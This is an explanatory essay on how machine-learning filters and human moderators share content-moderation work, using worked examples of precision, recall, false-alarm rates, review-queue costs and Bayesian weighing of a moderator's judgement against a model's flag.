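# Machine filtering before human review in content moderation, and why opaque model outputs burden moderators

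## How a filter and a human moderator share the work

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on the posts that break them. On large platforms, a machine-learning model (the filter) scans uploads and flags items that may break a rule. A person (the moderator) then reviews the flagged items and decides. Researchers call such a system mixed-initiative because software and a person each make part of the decision.

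Tang, Wu and colleagues (2021) described the arrangement as "filter first and review later" in *VideoModerator*, a paper on reviewing e-commerce livestreams. They thought it burdens moderators because, when a model is often wrong and gives no reasons, moderators must both judge the video and work out whether they or the model is right. How far that is true depends on details of the arrangement, which are easiest to see by following one video through it.

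### One video, from upload to training label

Suppose a platform bans the sale of a protected turtle species, and a seller uploads a ten-minute sales video that shows one of these turtles for ten seconds.

On TikTok nobody can watch the video yet. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes automated systems that first scan a post's images, audio, title, description and keywords. The filing does not give the formula that turns those signals into a decision, but Tang and colleagues spell one out for their own system. Their software takes one still frame per second from a video shorter than half an hour. Image models give each frame a number between 0 and 1 for each of many possible problems, such as a protected animal or an explicit picture. Other software turns the speech into text and counts risky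 words in each stretch of audio, again on a scale from 0 to 1. For every frame and every stretch of audio the system keeps only the highest number, and then it takes the average:

$$R(V) = \frac{1}{n+m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_s F_i^s + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_t A_j^t\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number of audio stretches, *F* is a frame's numbers, and *A* is an audio stretch's numbers. The result is the video's score, and any video that scores above a chosen threshold goes to a moderator.

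Leaving the audio aside, the ten-minute turtle video gives 600 frames. If the ten frames with the turtle score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the video scores about 0.064, compared with 0.05 without the turtle. Because a short violation barely raises the average of a long video, the threshold has to be low to catch it, which also sends many harmless videos to review. Tang and colleagues used this formula only until they had enough reviewed videos to train a neural network on the moderators' decisions, which they then used as the filter.

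According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, such as the one against hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a review team. TikTok publishes a video if its scan finds nothing, removes it automatically if confidence is high (mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity), and otherwise passes it to a moderator. In effect, moderators review the videos that fall between two thresholds. According to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), Meta has also begun using language models to screen out of review the posts that it is "highly confident" break no rule, so that reviewers can spend their time elsewhere.

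The turtle video falls in the middle, so it joins a review queue, the list of flagged items waiting for a person. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer gets a queue of posts to judge one by one. The order matters when reviewers don't have time for every item. Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so a doubtful post that is going viral may be reviewed before a near-certain violation that hardly anyone has seen.

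The moderator then decides. At the company where Tang and colleagues did their research, moderators had to watch the video, choose which policy it broke, and submit as evidence at least one screenshot with the matching risk tag or word. They had to justify their decisions, but the usual review tool showed them little of the model's information beyond a score.

If the moderator finds no violation, TikTok posts the video. If the moderator finds one, TikTok removes the video, tells the uploader why, and offers an appeal, which moderators also review. TikTok may also warn the uploader, suspend some of the account's features, or ban the account.

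Moderators at Meta also mark the policy that a post violates, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that the company uses these labels to train the models that search for harmful content. Tang and colleagues call their version of this loop "learning with reviewing". Violations that the filter misses don't produce corrected labels unless they reach moderators another way. On TikTok, this can happen through user reports, tips from partner organisations, and a second review of videos that have drawn many views. A moderator who confirms a wrong flag also trains the next version of the filter to repeat the mistake.

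### Why people see only a selection

Large platforms receive too many uploads for people to review them all. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported that TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded. That implies roughly 37 billion uploads for the quarter, or about 400 million a day. The moderators that Tang and colleagues studied each reviewed more than 10,000 short clips a day, which in an eight-hour shift is under three seconds a clip. Even at that speed, TikTok would need about 41,000 moderators on duty each day to look at every video once. Meta likewise says in *How technology detects violations* that its thousands of reviewers could not possibly get through all of its content.

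Platforms used to choose posts for review mostly by waiting for users to report them. Meta's reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on reported posts, and the company came to think this was a poor use of their time because many reports concerned trivial or plainly permitted posts. Reports also depend on users' willingness to file them. Tang and colleagues imagine the extreme case, in which every user has become a moderator and nobody enjoys the site. And a report can only come after someone has seen the post. Both companies still take reports. A moderator who handles one may well find nothing wrong, but is then disagreeing with the user who filed it and need not weigh a model's verdict.

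Full automation already accounts for most of TikTok's removals. Automated systems detected and took down 178.0 million of the 184.0 million videos it removed. In the European Union, Global Dating Insights reported, TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. These figures understate the moderators' share of the work because they count only removals and leave out items that moderators review and clear, which also take time.

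At Meta, the human share of moderation is shrinking fast. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut back on the contractors who supply many of its moderators. Relaying a Financial Times report, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) said that language models had replaced half of all human review requests by the summer, and that Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company keeps people for the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Moderators are therefore left with fewer cases, which are probably harder.

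### The terms, on 100 posts

If 10 of 100 posts break a rule, the prevalence of rule-breaking posts is 10%. A filter scores all 100 posts, and the platform has to choose a threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 30 | 8 |
| Violations among them | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | 21 | 2 |
| Violations missed | 1 | 4 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 30% | 75% |

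A false alarm is a flagged post that breaks no rule. Recall is the share of violating posts that the filter flags, which is 9 out of 10 at the low threshold. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, which is 9 out of 30 at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall, since every post flagged before stays flagged, but it usually lowers precision.

Most kinds of violation are far rarer than ten in a hundred. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at an estimated 0.15% to 0.16% of content views, rather than of posts. False alarms are much harder to avoid when violations are rarer.

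Platforms also publish a precision figure that is easy to misread. Meta's *Precision* defines it as the share of the content Meta acted on that truly broke a rule. This measures the whole system's output after any review, so it can be close to 100% even when moderators spend all day clearing false alarms. In the same report, Meta states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in a quarter, which is a share of all content rather than of the content Meta acted on. If a platform removed the 8 posts above the high threshold without review, its wrongful removals would be a tolerable-sounding 2% of all posts but 25% of the posts it took down.

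An opaque output is a label or score without reasons or evidence the moderator can check. For example, "protected products, 0.83" doesn't show where in the video to look or which rule applies. An explanation, by contrast, might be a box around the turtle or the sentence of the policy that forbids selling it. How opaque the outputs are depends on the system's design and varies between platforms. TikTok has technology that picks out suspect items in video frames for its moderators. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that summarise long evidence for reviewers and draft explanations tied to the policy.

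### Three claims about the burden

In the introduction to their paper, Tang and colleagues argue for a better review tool on the grounds that the models have low accuracy on real-world videos and a "black box" character. They add that the models' results can contradict the moderator's own judgement, and the moderator then has to decide which judgement is right as well as review the video. The introduction doesn't measure these problems, and it treats as one complaint three burdens that can occur separately and need different remedies.

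One is that false alarms waste review time. Later in the paper, Tang and colleagues describe moderators going through large numbers of normal videos that a model had wrongly selected. With the low threshold above, a moderator reads 30 posts instead of 100, so the 21 false alarms are a burden only compared with a filter that finds the same 9 violations with fewer false alarms. Moderators are also needed because filters raise some false alarms, since a filter that never raised one could remove posts by itself. Still, each false alarm takes time to review, even if the moderator never sees a score.

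The second claim is that an output without reasons is hard to check. This seems doubtful for a one-line comment, because the moderator can read all the evidence in a second or two. It is more plausible for a long video. To confirm the flag on the turtle video, the moderator has to find the relevant ten seconds in ten minutes of footage. A false alarm takes even longer to check, because the moderator can rule out a violation only by watching to the end, so opaque outputs and false alarms each increase the time lost to the other.

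Third, disagreeing with the model takes extra thought. This happens only when moderators know what the model concluded and have reached a different view. Hiding the output would remove the extra effort, but also any help the output gave. A disagreement may also be the moderator's mistake rather than a false alarm, for instance if they skipped past the turtle, and then the second look is worthwhile. Explanations might not reduce the effort, since they give the moderator more to disagree with. In the study's user test, the one reported case of people stopping to wonder whether the model was right came with the tool that displayed more of the model's findings. Some moderators may never stop to wonder. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance, takes very little effort, so a quick decision is poor evidence that the arrangement is working.

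All of this is cognitive burden, meaning time and mental effort, which is separate from the distress of looking at violent or abusive material. A false alarm, for example, may take several minutes to review without upsetting anyone. One burden can even grow as the other shrinks. TikTok reports that its moderators removed 60% fewer videos for shocking and graphic content over 2024 as automated systems took on more of them. That leaves people with material such as misinformation and hate speech, where the company thinks context and nuance matter more, so their work becomes less upsetting but possibly requires more thought.

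Arithmetic can settle much of the claim about false alarms, because prevalence, recall and precision together determine how many harmless items reach the queue. Simulations can show how that number changes when a platform selects posts by a different rule. Converting the number into hours requires review times from platforms' own systems. Testing the claim about opaque outputs requires experiments in which people judge the same items with and without reasons for the model's output. The experimenters need to record both speed and accuracy, since reasons could easily improve one and harm the other. The effect of disagreement between moderator and model is the hardest to isolate. The cleanest test would show the model's verdict to some reviewers, hide it from others, and compare how long each group takes on items the model got wrong. Field trials that change how moderators settle difficult cases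 provide less direct evidence. Interviews and staff accounts can inform any of the three claims, but a moderator who complains that the software makes the job harder could be describing any of these problems.

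## How many false alarms a high-recall filter sends to moderators

The share of a review queue that is harmless depends on the prevalence of violations, the filter's recall, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless posts that it flags. The false-alarm rate can differ widely from the share of flagged posts that are harmless, though the two are easy to confuse. A filter that flags only 2% of harmless posts can still produce a queue of mostly harmless posts, because nearly all posts are harmless.

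### From prevalence to precision

Call the prevalence *p*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Out of *N* posts, *pN* break the rule, and the filter flags *rpN* of those. The other (1 − *p*)*N* posts are harmless, and the filter flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of them. Dividing the flagged violations by all the flagged posts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

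Suppose a million posts arrive and 0.29% of them are hate speech, which leaves 2,900 violations and 997,100 harmless posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports that percentage as the average across eight languages on Twitter. Suppose also that each review takes 18 seconds, as in an experiment with moderators in *Explainability and hate speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024). The filter's recall and false-alarm rate are assumptions, because real figures are hard to find. Companies' transparency reports rarely include them, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

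| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (assumed) | 95% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate (assumed) | 2% | 8% |
| Violations flagged | 2,755 | 2,871 |
| False alarms | 19,942 | 79,768 |
| Posts in the queue | 22,697 | 82,639 |
| Precision | 12% | 3.5% |
| Review time | 113 hours | 413 hours |
| Violations missed | 145 | 29 |

At the higher threshold, moderators see about seven false alarms for every violation and need 14 eight-hour shifts to review the queue. The lower threshold raises those figures to about 28 false alarms and 52 shifts. Either is far less work than reading all million posts, which would take 5,000 hours, or 625 shifts.

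The assumed error rates are probably too low. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested nine general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. None had a recall above 92.5% or a false-alarm rate below 5.7%. The model with the fewest false alarms, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, missed a quarter of the harmful items. At its error rates, the queue in the example would hold about 59,000 posts, of which 3.7% would be harmful. The comparison is rough, because the models were small or are now out of date, and one benchmark includes harmless prompts designed to trigger false alarms from over-cautious models. But ordinary posts are also hard to classify. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall on tweets.

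Precision also depends on how common violations are where a platform uses the filter. With the same 95% recall and 2% false-alarm rate, precision would be 98% on a test set in which half the posts are violations, and 84% on a forum where a tenth are. A good result on a balanced test set therefore gives little idea of what share of the posts in moderators' queue will be false alarms.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. Its precision was 58% and its recall 33%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the non-toxic comments. If only 0.29% of the comments had been toxic, the same error rates would have given a precision of 6%.

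The keyword filter's accuracy, the share of comments it classified correctly, was also nearly 95%, even though it missed two thirds of the toxic comments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read this as precision and recall. The worked example supports them, because a filter that flags nothing would be 99.7% accurate there, which is higher than the accuracy at either threshold in the table.

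When violations are rare, precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. Catching every violation would raise the higher-threshold filter's precision only from 12.1% to 12.7%, while halving its false alarms instead would raise precision to 21.6%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a paper on Pinterest's use of a language model to label samples of posts. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's positive labels wrong. They therefore tune the model's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping recall above a set minimum.

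### What the last few violations cost

Lowering the threshold in the example catches 116 more violations and adds 59,942 posts to the queue. Each extra violation therefore requires 517 extra reviews, or about two hours and 35 minutes of a moderator's time. This is hard to see from the average over the whole longer queue, which is 29 reviews per violation and may sound tolerable.

Only 0.19% of the added posts are violations, so a moderator would find violations more often by picking posts at random from the original million. The filter still helps at this lower threshold, because about one in 6,700 of the posts it left unflagged at the higher threshold is a violation, and the added posts have 13 times that rate. The filter had already flagged the easy cases at the higher threshold, and the remaining violations look much like other posts.

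The lower threshold requires 517 reviews per extra violation whatever the type of content, but the hours those reviews take vary greatly. The moderators that Tang and colleagues studied spent under three seconds on a short clip, and at that speed the lower threshold would add 48 hours instead of 300. If each item were a ten-minute video that the moderator had to watch in full, it would add nearly 10,000 hours.

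Using one average time for all reviews may also underestimate how long moderators spend on false alarms. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest checked the language model's wrong labels, most of the posts were borderline under the policy and few were plainly innocent. If a filter's false alarms are similar, moderators can't approve them at a glance and may well spend longer on them than on clear violations.

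### Why a platform may still choose high recall

A platform may accept this work if it thinks a missed violation is much worse than a wasted review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) sets out the costs for a post with probability *q* of breaking the rule. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a miss, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a wrongful removal. Sending it to a moderator costs the same whether or not it breaks the rule.

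Without moderators, the platform should remove a post when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{wrongful removal}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{wrongful removal}}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, this threshold is 10%, and nine out of ten posts just above it would be harmless. With moderators, the platform can also send a post for review. Review is better than leaving the post up when *q* is above the loss from a review divided by the loss from a miss. It is better than removal when *q* is below 1 minus the loss from a review divided by the loss from a wrongful removal. Posts with *q* between these two values form the review queue.

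Human review makes high recall more acceptable because a false alarm takes a few seconds of a moderator's time instead of automatically removing a user's post. Moderators will still remove some of these posts by mistake. If they wrongly upheld 1% of the false alarms, the higher threshold would lead to about 200 wrongful removals and the lower one to about 800.

In the example, the lower threshold is worth using if missing a violation costs more than doing 517 reviews. Those reviews cost about $52 at $20 an hour, the wage Tonneau and colleagues assume for English-language moderators. A platform could easily put the cost of missing a threat of violence above that and the cost of missing a mild slur below it, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each rule.

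If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, flagging nothing would be better than sending moderators a queue. In the example, flagging nothing makes 2,900 errors, while the filter with the higher threshold makes 20,087. Hu found the same pattern when comparing language models by the total penalty for their errors. Where at most 5% of content was harmful, the model with the lowest total missed 54% of the harmful content but ranked best because it raised few false alarms. A larger penalty for misses favoured models with higher recall.

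The case for high recall therefore depends on how much harm a missed post does, and on who estimates that harm. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the costs of a review and of an undetected error for Zefr, a company that uses language models and human reviewers to moderate content. They based the first on reviewers' pay and the second on the customers an error would drive away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so it would be worthwhile only when the model was at least 64% likely to be wrong. At that ratio, most of the posts in either of the example's queues would not be worth reviewing. But lost customers are a narrow measure of harm, since the person a post threatens may not be a customer.

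*Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, covers software that compares uploads with known abusive images. If a platform tunes this software for recall, Ofcom expects it to have people review a larger share of the matches, because more of them will be false. Ofcom accepts less review where the platform has good reason to trust the matches and waiting for a moderator would delay removal.

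The cost rules work only if the score is a calibrated probability, and often it isn't one. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 news comments that human raters had judged. When the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of the raters had called it toxic. A platform that used such scores in the formula without correcting them would remove many posts that belong in the review queue.

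### Removing the clearly harmful or skipping the clearly harmless

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two ways a platform can use a threshold to save moderators' time. The model can automatically remove user-reported content that it classifies as harmful with high confidence, or it can screen everything newly posted and automatically skip what it classifies as harmless with high confidence. In both cases, moderators review the rest.

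An automatic mistake on reported content takes down a harmless post, while one on new content leaves a violation online. The worked example covers new content. With a recall of 95%, the filter wrongly skips 5% of violations, and with a false-alarm rate of 2%, it sends 2% of harmless posts to moderators.

Son and colleagues tried both on a Korean hate speech dataset, requiring at least 90% of the automatic decisions to be right. Their best method automatically removed 94% of the harmful comments but automatically skipped only 31% of the harmless ones. When they required 97.5% of the decisions to be right, the best results fell to 79% and 14%. They suspect that skipping is harder because a comment has to pass all nine checks for types of hate speech, whereas failing one is enough for removal.

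The gap may be different on a real platform, because a dataset collected to study hate speech contains far more of it than ordinary traffic does. A 90% target would also be useless for skipping new posts at a prevalence of 0.29%, because a filter that skipped every post would be right 99.7% of the time. For new content, the platform has to limit the share of violations that the filter skips. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that does this. The company picks the threshold to meet a target miss rate, and that threshold determines the length of the queue.

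Some platforms, such as TikTok, remove some posts automatically and send others to moderators. Automatic removal shortens the queue only a little. If the platform in the example automatically removed the 2,000 clearest violations, it would save moderators 10 of their 113 hours. The rest of the queue would contain 755 violations among 20,697 posts, so its precision would fall from 12% to 3.6%. Moderators would do almost as much work and find violations much less often, even though the filter was no worse.

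### What the queue hides

Moderators reviewing the example's shorter queue can count its 2,755 violations and 19,942 false alarms, but not the 145 violations the filter missed, because those never reached them. The queue would look the same if the filter had missed 14,500. A platform that judged the filter only by its moderators' decisions would know its precision fairly well but couldn't calculate its recall.

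A moderation service can seem to be doing well if only the posts it labelled are checked, even when it misses most harmful posts. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful and agreed with 84% of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful, of which the service had labelled only six. That puts its recall at 22%, although with so few harmful posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. The researchers judged the posts themselves, and the results reflect the combined work of software and people, not a filter alone.

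The bias also affects the filter's training. Gao and colleagues explain that people at Pinterest normally review the items the model escalates, but the items it passes are mostly labelled only if an audit selects them. Retraining on the available labels can therefore "amplify blind spots". For instance, if a filter doesn't recognise a new slur, posts containing it stay out of the review queue, and the next version has few examples to learn from.

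The remedy is to have people review some posts that the filter did not flag, and to weight each one by the inverse of its chance of being picked. Gao and colleagues call this inverse propensity weighting. If a platform audits 1% of its unflagged posts, each violation found counts as 100. In the example, the audit would cover 9,773 posts and probably find one or two violations. The platform would estimate that the filter misses 3.5% of all violations if the audit found one, or 6.8% if it found two. The true figure is 5%, so the estimate is right on average but very noisy, and the audit adds 49 hours of reviewing posts that are almost all harmless.

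Most platforms cannot precisely estimate the prevalence of violations among unflagged posts from a plain random sample. Wei and colleagues aim to estimate it to within 20%, with 95% confidence. At the example's rate of one in 6,700, reaching that precision with such a sample would take around 650,000 reviews. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) describes rates this low and lower at a large social network, where auditors could go many days without finding a violation. The network reported an upper bound on the prevalence instead of a best guess.

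Wei and colleagues grouped unflagged comments by a second model's score and sampled more heavily from the groups where the answer was least certain, which reduced the number of reviews needed by up to half. Ofcom mentions this kind of sampling, along with user reports and complaints, as a way to find content that the software failed to detect. Reports alone would not give a fair estimate of how much the software missed, since users choose what to report.

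Dobi and colleagues sample posts at random, favoring those with more views and higher risk scores from a model, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Every post has some chance of selection, even if its risk score is low, so the model's failure to flag some risky posts doesn't bias the estimate. Pinterest uses a language model to label the daily sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and people check a random subset of the labels.

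## What it takes to decide whether the model or the moderator is right

If a moderator judges a flagged post harmless, either the filter or the moderator is wrong. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the chance of each. The calculation requires the filter's precision, the share of violations the moderator catches, and the share of harmless posts the moderator clears.

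### Weighing a flag against a first impression

Take a moderator who catches 85% of violations and clears 90% of harmless items. Before the moderator looks, the chance that a flagged item breaks a rule is the precision, *P*. This moderator mistakes 15% of violations for harmless items and sees 90% of harmless items as harmless. Once the moderator has looked and found nothing wrong, the chance of a violation is therefore

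$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{flagged, looks harmless}) = \frac{0.15P}{0.15P + 0.90(1-P)}$$

If 35% of such flags are right, the chance that the item is a violation is about 8%, and the moderator should clear it. If 95% are right, the chance is about 76%, and the moderator has probably missed something. The flag outweighs the moderator's view only when the filter's precision is above about 86%, or six correct flags for every false alarm, because a harmless item is six times as likely as a violation to look harmless to this moderator.

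| Precision of the flags | Share of flags the moderator disagrees with | Chance of a violation if the moderator thinks the item harmless | Chance of a violation if the moderator agrees with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 87% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 12% | 81% | 2% | 54% |
| 35% | 64% | 8% | 82% |
| 86% | 26% | 50% | 98% |
| 95% | 19% | 76% | 99% |

The precisions of 3.5% and 12% come from the two queues in the earlier hate speech example. In queues like these, overruling a flag is fairly safe, but upholding one is riskier. At 12% precision, nearly half of the posts that look like violations to this moderator are harmless. Moderators with time for a second look should spend it on the flags they are about to uphold.

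The precision above which a moderator should defer to the flag also depends on the moderator's skill and on how bad each kind of mistake is. This threshold falls to 73% for a moderator who catches 70% of violations and clears 80% of harmless items. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, an item should be removed once the chance that it is a violation exceeds 10%, and the original moderator should defer to the flag once its precision exceeds 40%.

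The moderator needs to know the filter's precision for the type of item under review, which may be far from its average. Suppose a queue holds 2,000 flags for protected animals, 95% of them right, and 2,000 for misleading health claims, 35% of them right. A moderator who knows only the overall precision of 65% should clear every item that looks harmless and remove the rest, which would leave 390 violations online and remove 140 harmless items. A moderator who knew both figures would remove all the flagged animal items and clear only the health claims that looked harmless. That would leave 105 violations online and remove 230 harmless items, reducing the total number of mistakes from 530 to 335.

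An opaque output doesn't supply these figures. The label "protected animal" helps a moderator only if they know how often that label is right. A calibrated score could convey the same information, but Yadav's commercial model gave a 97% chance of toxicity to comments that only 49% of raters, on average, called toxic. If 49% were the true precision, a moderator who thought such a comment harmless would be right 86% of the time. If the same moderator trusted the 97% score, they would conclude that there was an 84% chance of a violation and remove the comment. A platform could fix this part of the problem without explaining the model, by showing how often moderators have upheld similar flags.

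A computer can also weigh the person's judgment against the model's. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses Bayes' rule to combine a person's label with a model's calibrated probabilities. In one example, a person mistook a bear for a dog, the model gave "bear" a probability of 78%, and the combination gave it 74%. Over a set of distorted photographs, people were wrong 10.0% of the time, the model 11.1% and the combination 6.6%. The gain depends on having a probability for each picture, because a rule that always sides with the same party in a disagreement can do no better than that party alone.

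Facebook has used a similar system for its reviewers. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software called CLARA that estimates each reviewer's error rates and treats a model's score as the opinion of an artificial reviewer. CLARA combines these opinions itself, so moderators only have to judge the post. It requests another human review only when the combined opinions leave too much doubt, which saved up to 20% of reviews compared with taking a majority vote.

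### When the filter and the moderator make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the model and the moderator err independently. The moderator must be as likely to catch posts that break a rule, and as likely to clear harmless ones, whether or not the model flagged them. Kerrigan and colleagues concede that this is unlikely to be exactly true, though they found only weak dependence in their picture sets. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a paper on models that adapt to their users, defends the assumption for easy cases, where human mistakes are rare and more or less random. But a review queue contains many hard cases. Nguyen and colleagues observe that reviewers' mistakes often correlate with the difficulty of the item, which the model's score may also reflect.

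Shared mistakes affect agreement much more than disagreement when the filter has high recall. Suppose the filter flags 95% of violations and 2% of harmless posts. A moderator who catches 85% of all violations can then catch at most about 89% of the flagged ones. But the false alarms are a small and unusual selection of harmless posts, such as videos of plastic turtles or posts that quote a slur to condemn it. The moderator could clear only 60% of these and still clear 90% of all harmless posts.

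With those error rates and a precision of 35%, an item the moderator thinks harmless has a 9% chance of being a violation, close to the 8% under independence. But when the moderator agrees with the flag, the chance is only 55%, compared with 82% under independence, because the filter and the moderator may have made the same mistake. A platform can avoid wrongly assuming independence by measuring its moderators' accuracy on flagged items instead of on a general test set.

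### How much time a disagreement can cost

Even if moderators reach the right answer, the model's output may slow them down. Compare reviewing a flagged item with the output on screen and without it. Suppose the output saves *s* seconds when the moderator agrees with it and costs *c* extra seconds when they disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of items, the average saving per item is (1 − *d*)*s* − *dc*, which is positive only if

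$$d < \frac{s}{s+c}$$

Assuming the model's output saves moderators 6 seconds when they agree with it and adds 12 when they disagree, showing it saves time overall only if they disagree with fewer than a third of the flags. At 95% precision, the moderator in the table disagrees with 19% of them, and the output saves 2.6 seconds an item. At 35% precision, it adds 5.5 seconds an item. In the shorter hate speech queue, where precision is 12%, it would add about 54 hours to the original 113. The output would save time there only if each agreement saved more than four times as many seconds as each disagreement added.

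That is probably too pessimistic, because *c* is unlikely to stay the same at every precision. A moderator who knows that seven out of eight flags are false has little reason to think again before clearing one. A second look is most useful when the flag and the moderator's first impression are about equally good evidence. Deciding who is right should therefore be hardest with a fairly accurate filter, whereas Tang and colleagues complained about models that are often wrong. Their complaint is more convincing if moderators don't know how often the model is wrong and so think through each disagreement from scratch. They observed only one such slowdown, on a false alarm, which is too little to estimate *c* from.

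### How people respond to repeated false alarms

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with alarms in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and these often occur because designers chose a threshold without considering how rare the danger was. Abuse is automating whatever can be automated and leaving the operator with the rest. A moderator's job can come close to this if the queue contains only what the filter could not settle.

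Disuse may be a sensible response to bad alarms. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), people did a tracking task while responding to warnings of varying precision. They responded quickly when most warnings were true and slowly when few were, and their strategies were close to optimal given the bonuses and penalties.

Whether people ignore false alarms depends heavily on whether they can check them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 students oversaw a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of faults and went off for 40% of sound products. Only the fault rate varied, which gave the alarms a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

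When participants had no way to check an alarm, they acted on almost all alarms at the two highest precision levels, but at the lowest level they were acting on only about 16% by the second half of the session. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. In another experiment, participants could check an alarm in about eight seconds. Nobody at the two lowest precision levels ignored alarms that often, and they checked nearly all of them, even when nine out of ten were false. Lengthening the check to 14 seconds changed little, but when participants were given a third task, a quarter of those with the least precise alarms ignored almost all of them.

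Moderators can always check a flag by looking at the post, so these results suggest they will tolerate many false alarms if they have enough time. But when precision was 50% or lower, participants who could check alarms completed about a fifth less of their other work than those who could not.

The results also suggest that people can make more mistakes on alarms from a more precise filter. When participants could check the alarms, they made the right decision on 98% of them at 10% precision but on only 87% at 90% precision, because they often acted on the more precise alarms without checking. This is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, although it was a reasonable risk in the experiment, where participants lost only a couple of points for an error. A moderator who did the same would wrongly remove posts. Moderators' checks are also fallible, while those in the experiment always revealed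 the truth.

Designers disagree about what this implies for the threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic monitor as two detectors whose errors partly overlap. They found that the best threshold for the monitor alone is not the best for the pair, and advised considering the operator's workload when setting it. In their analysis, the pair may outperform the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. But Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a traffic alert that produced four false alarms for every miss. The pilots obeyed it less readily than an alert with equal numbers of each, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. The case for tolerating false alarms is stronger in moderation, because the pilots could also watch the traffic themselves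 when the alert was silent, while moderators never see most unflagged posts.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

If moderators are willing to check, an explanation is useful when it makes the check quicker than judging the item from scratch. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is the only way explanations improve an individual decision. Its main example is a maze. If software only reports that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check works even if the software found its answer some other way.

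Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the two together did not do better, and in the remaining three they did, but a confidence score without the explanation worked too. One of the 21 was toxicity detection with the influential words highlighted. A highlighted slur shows which word influenced the model, but the moderator still has to read the whole comment to tell an attack from a quotation. The list fits the theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer very neatly, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

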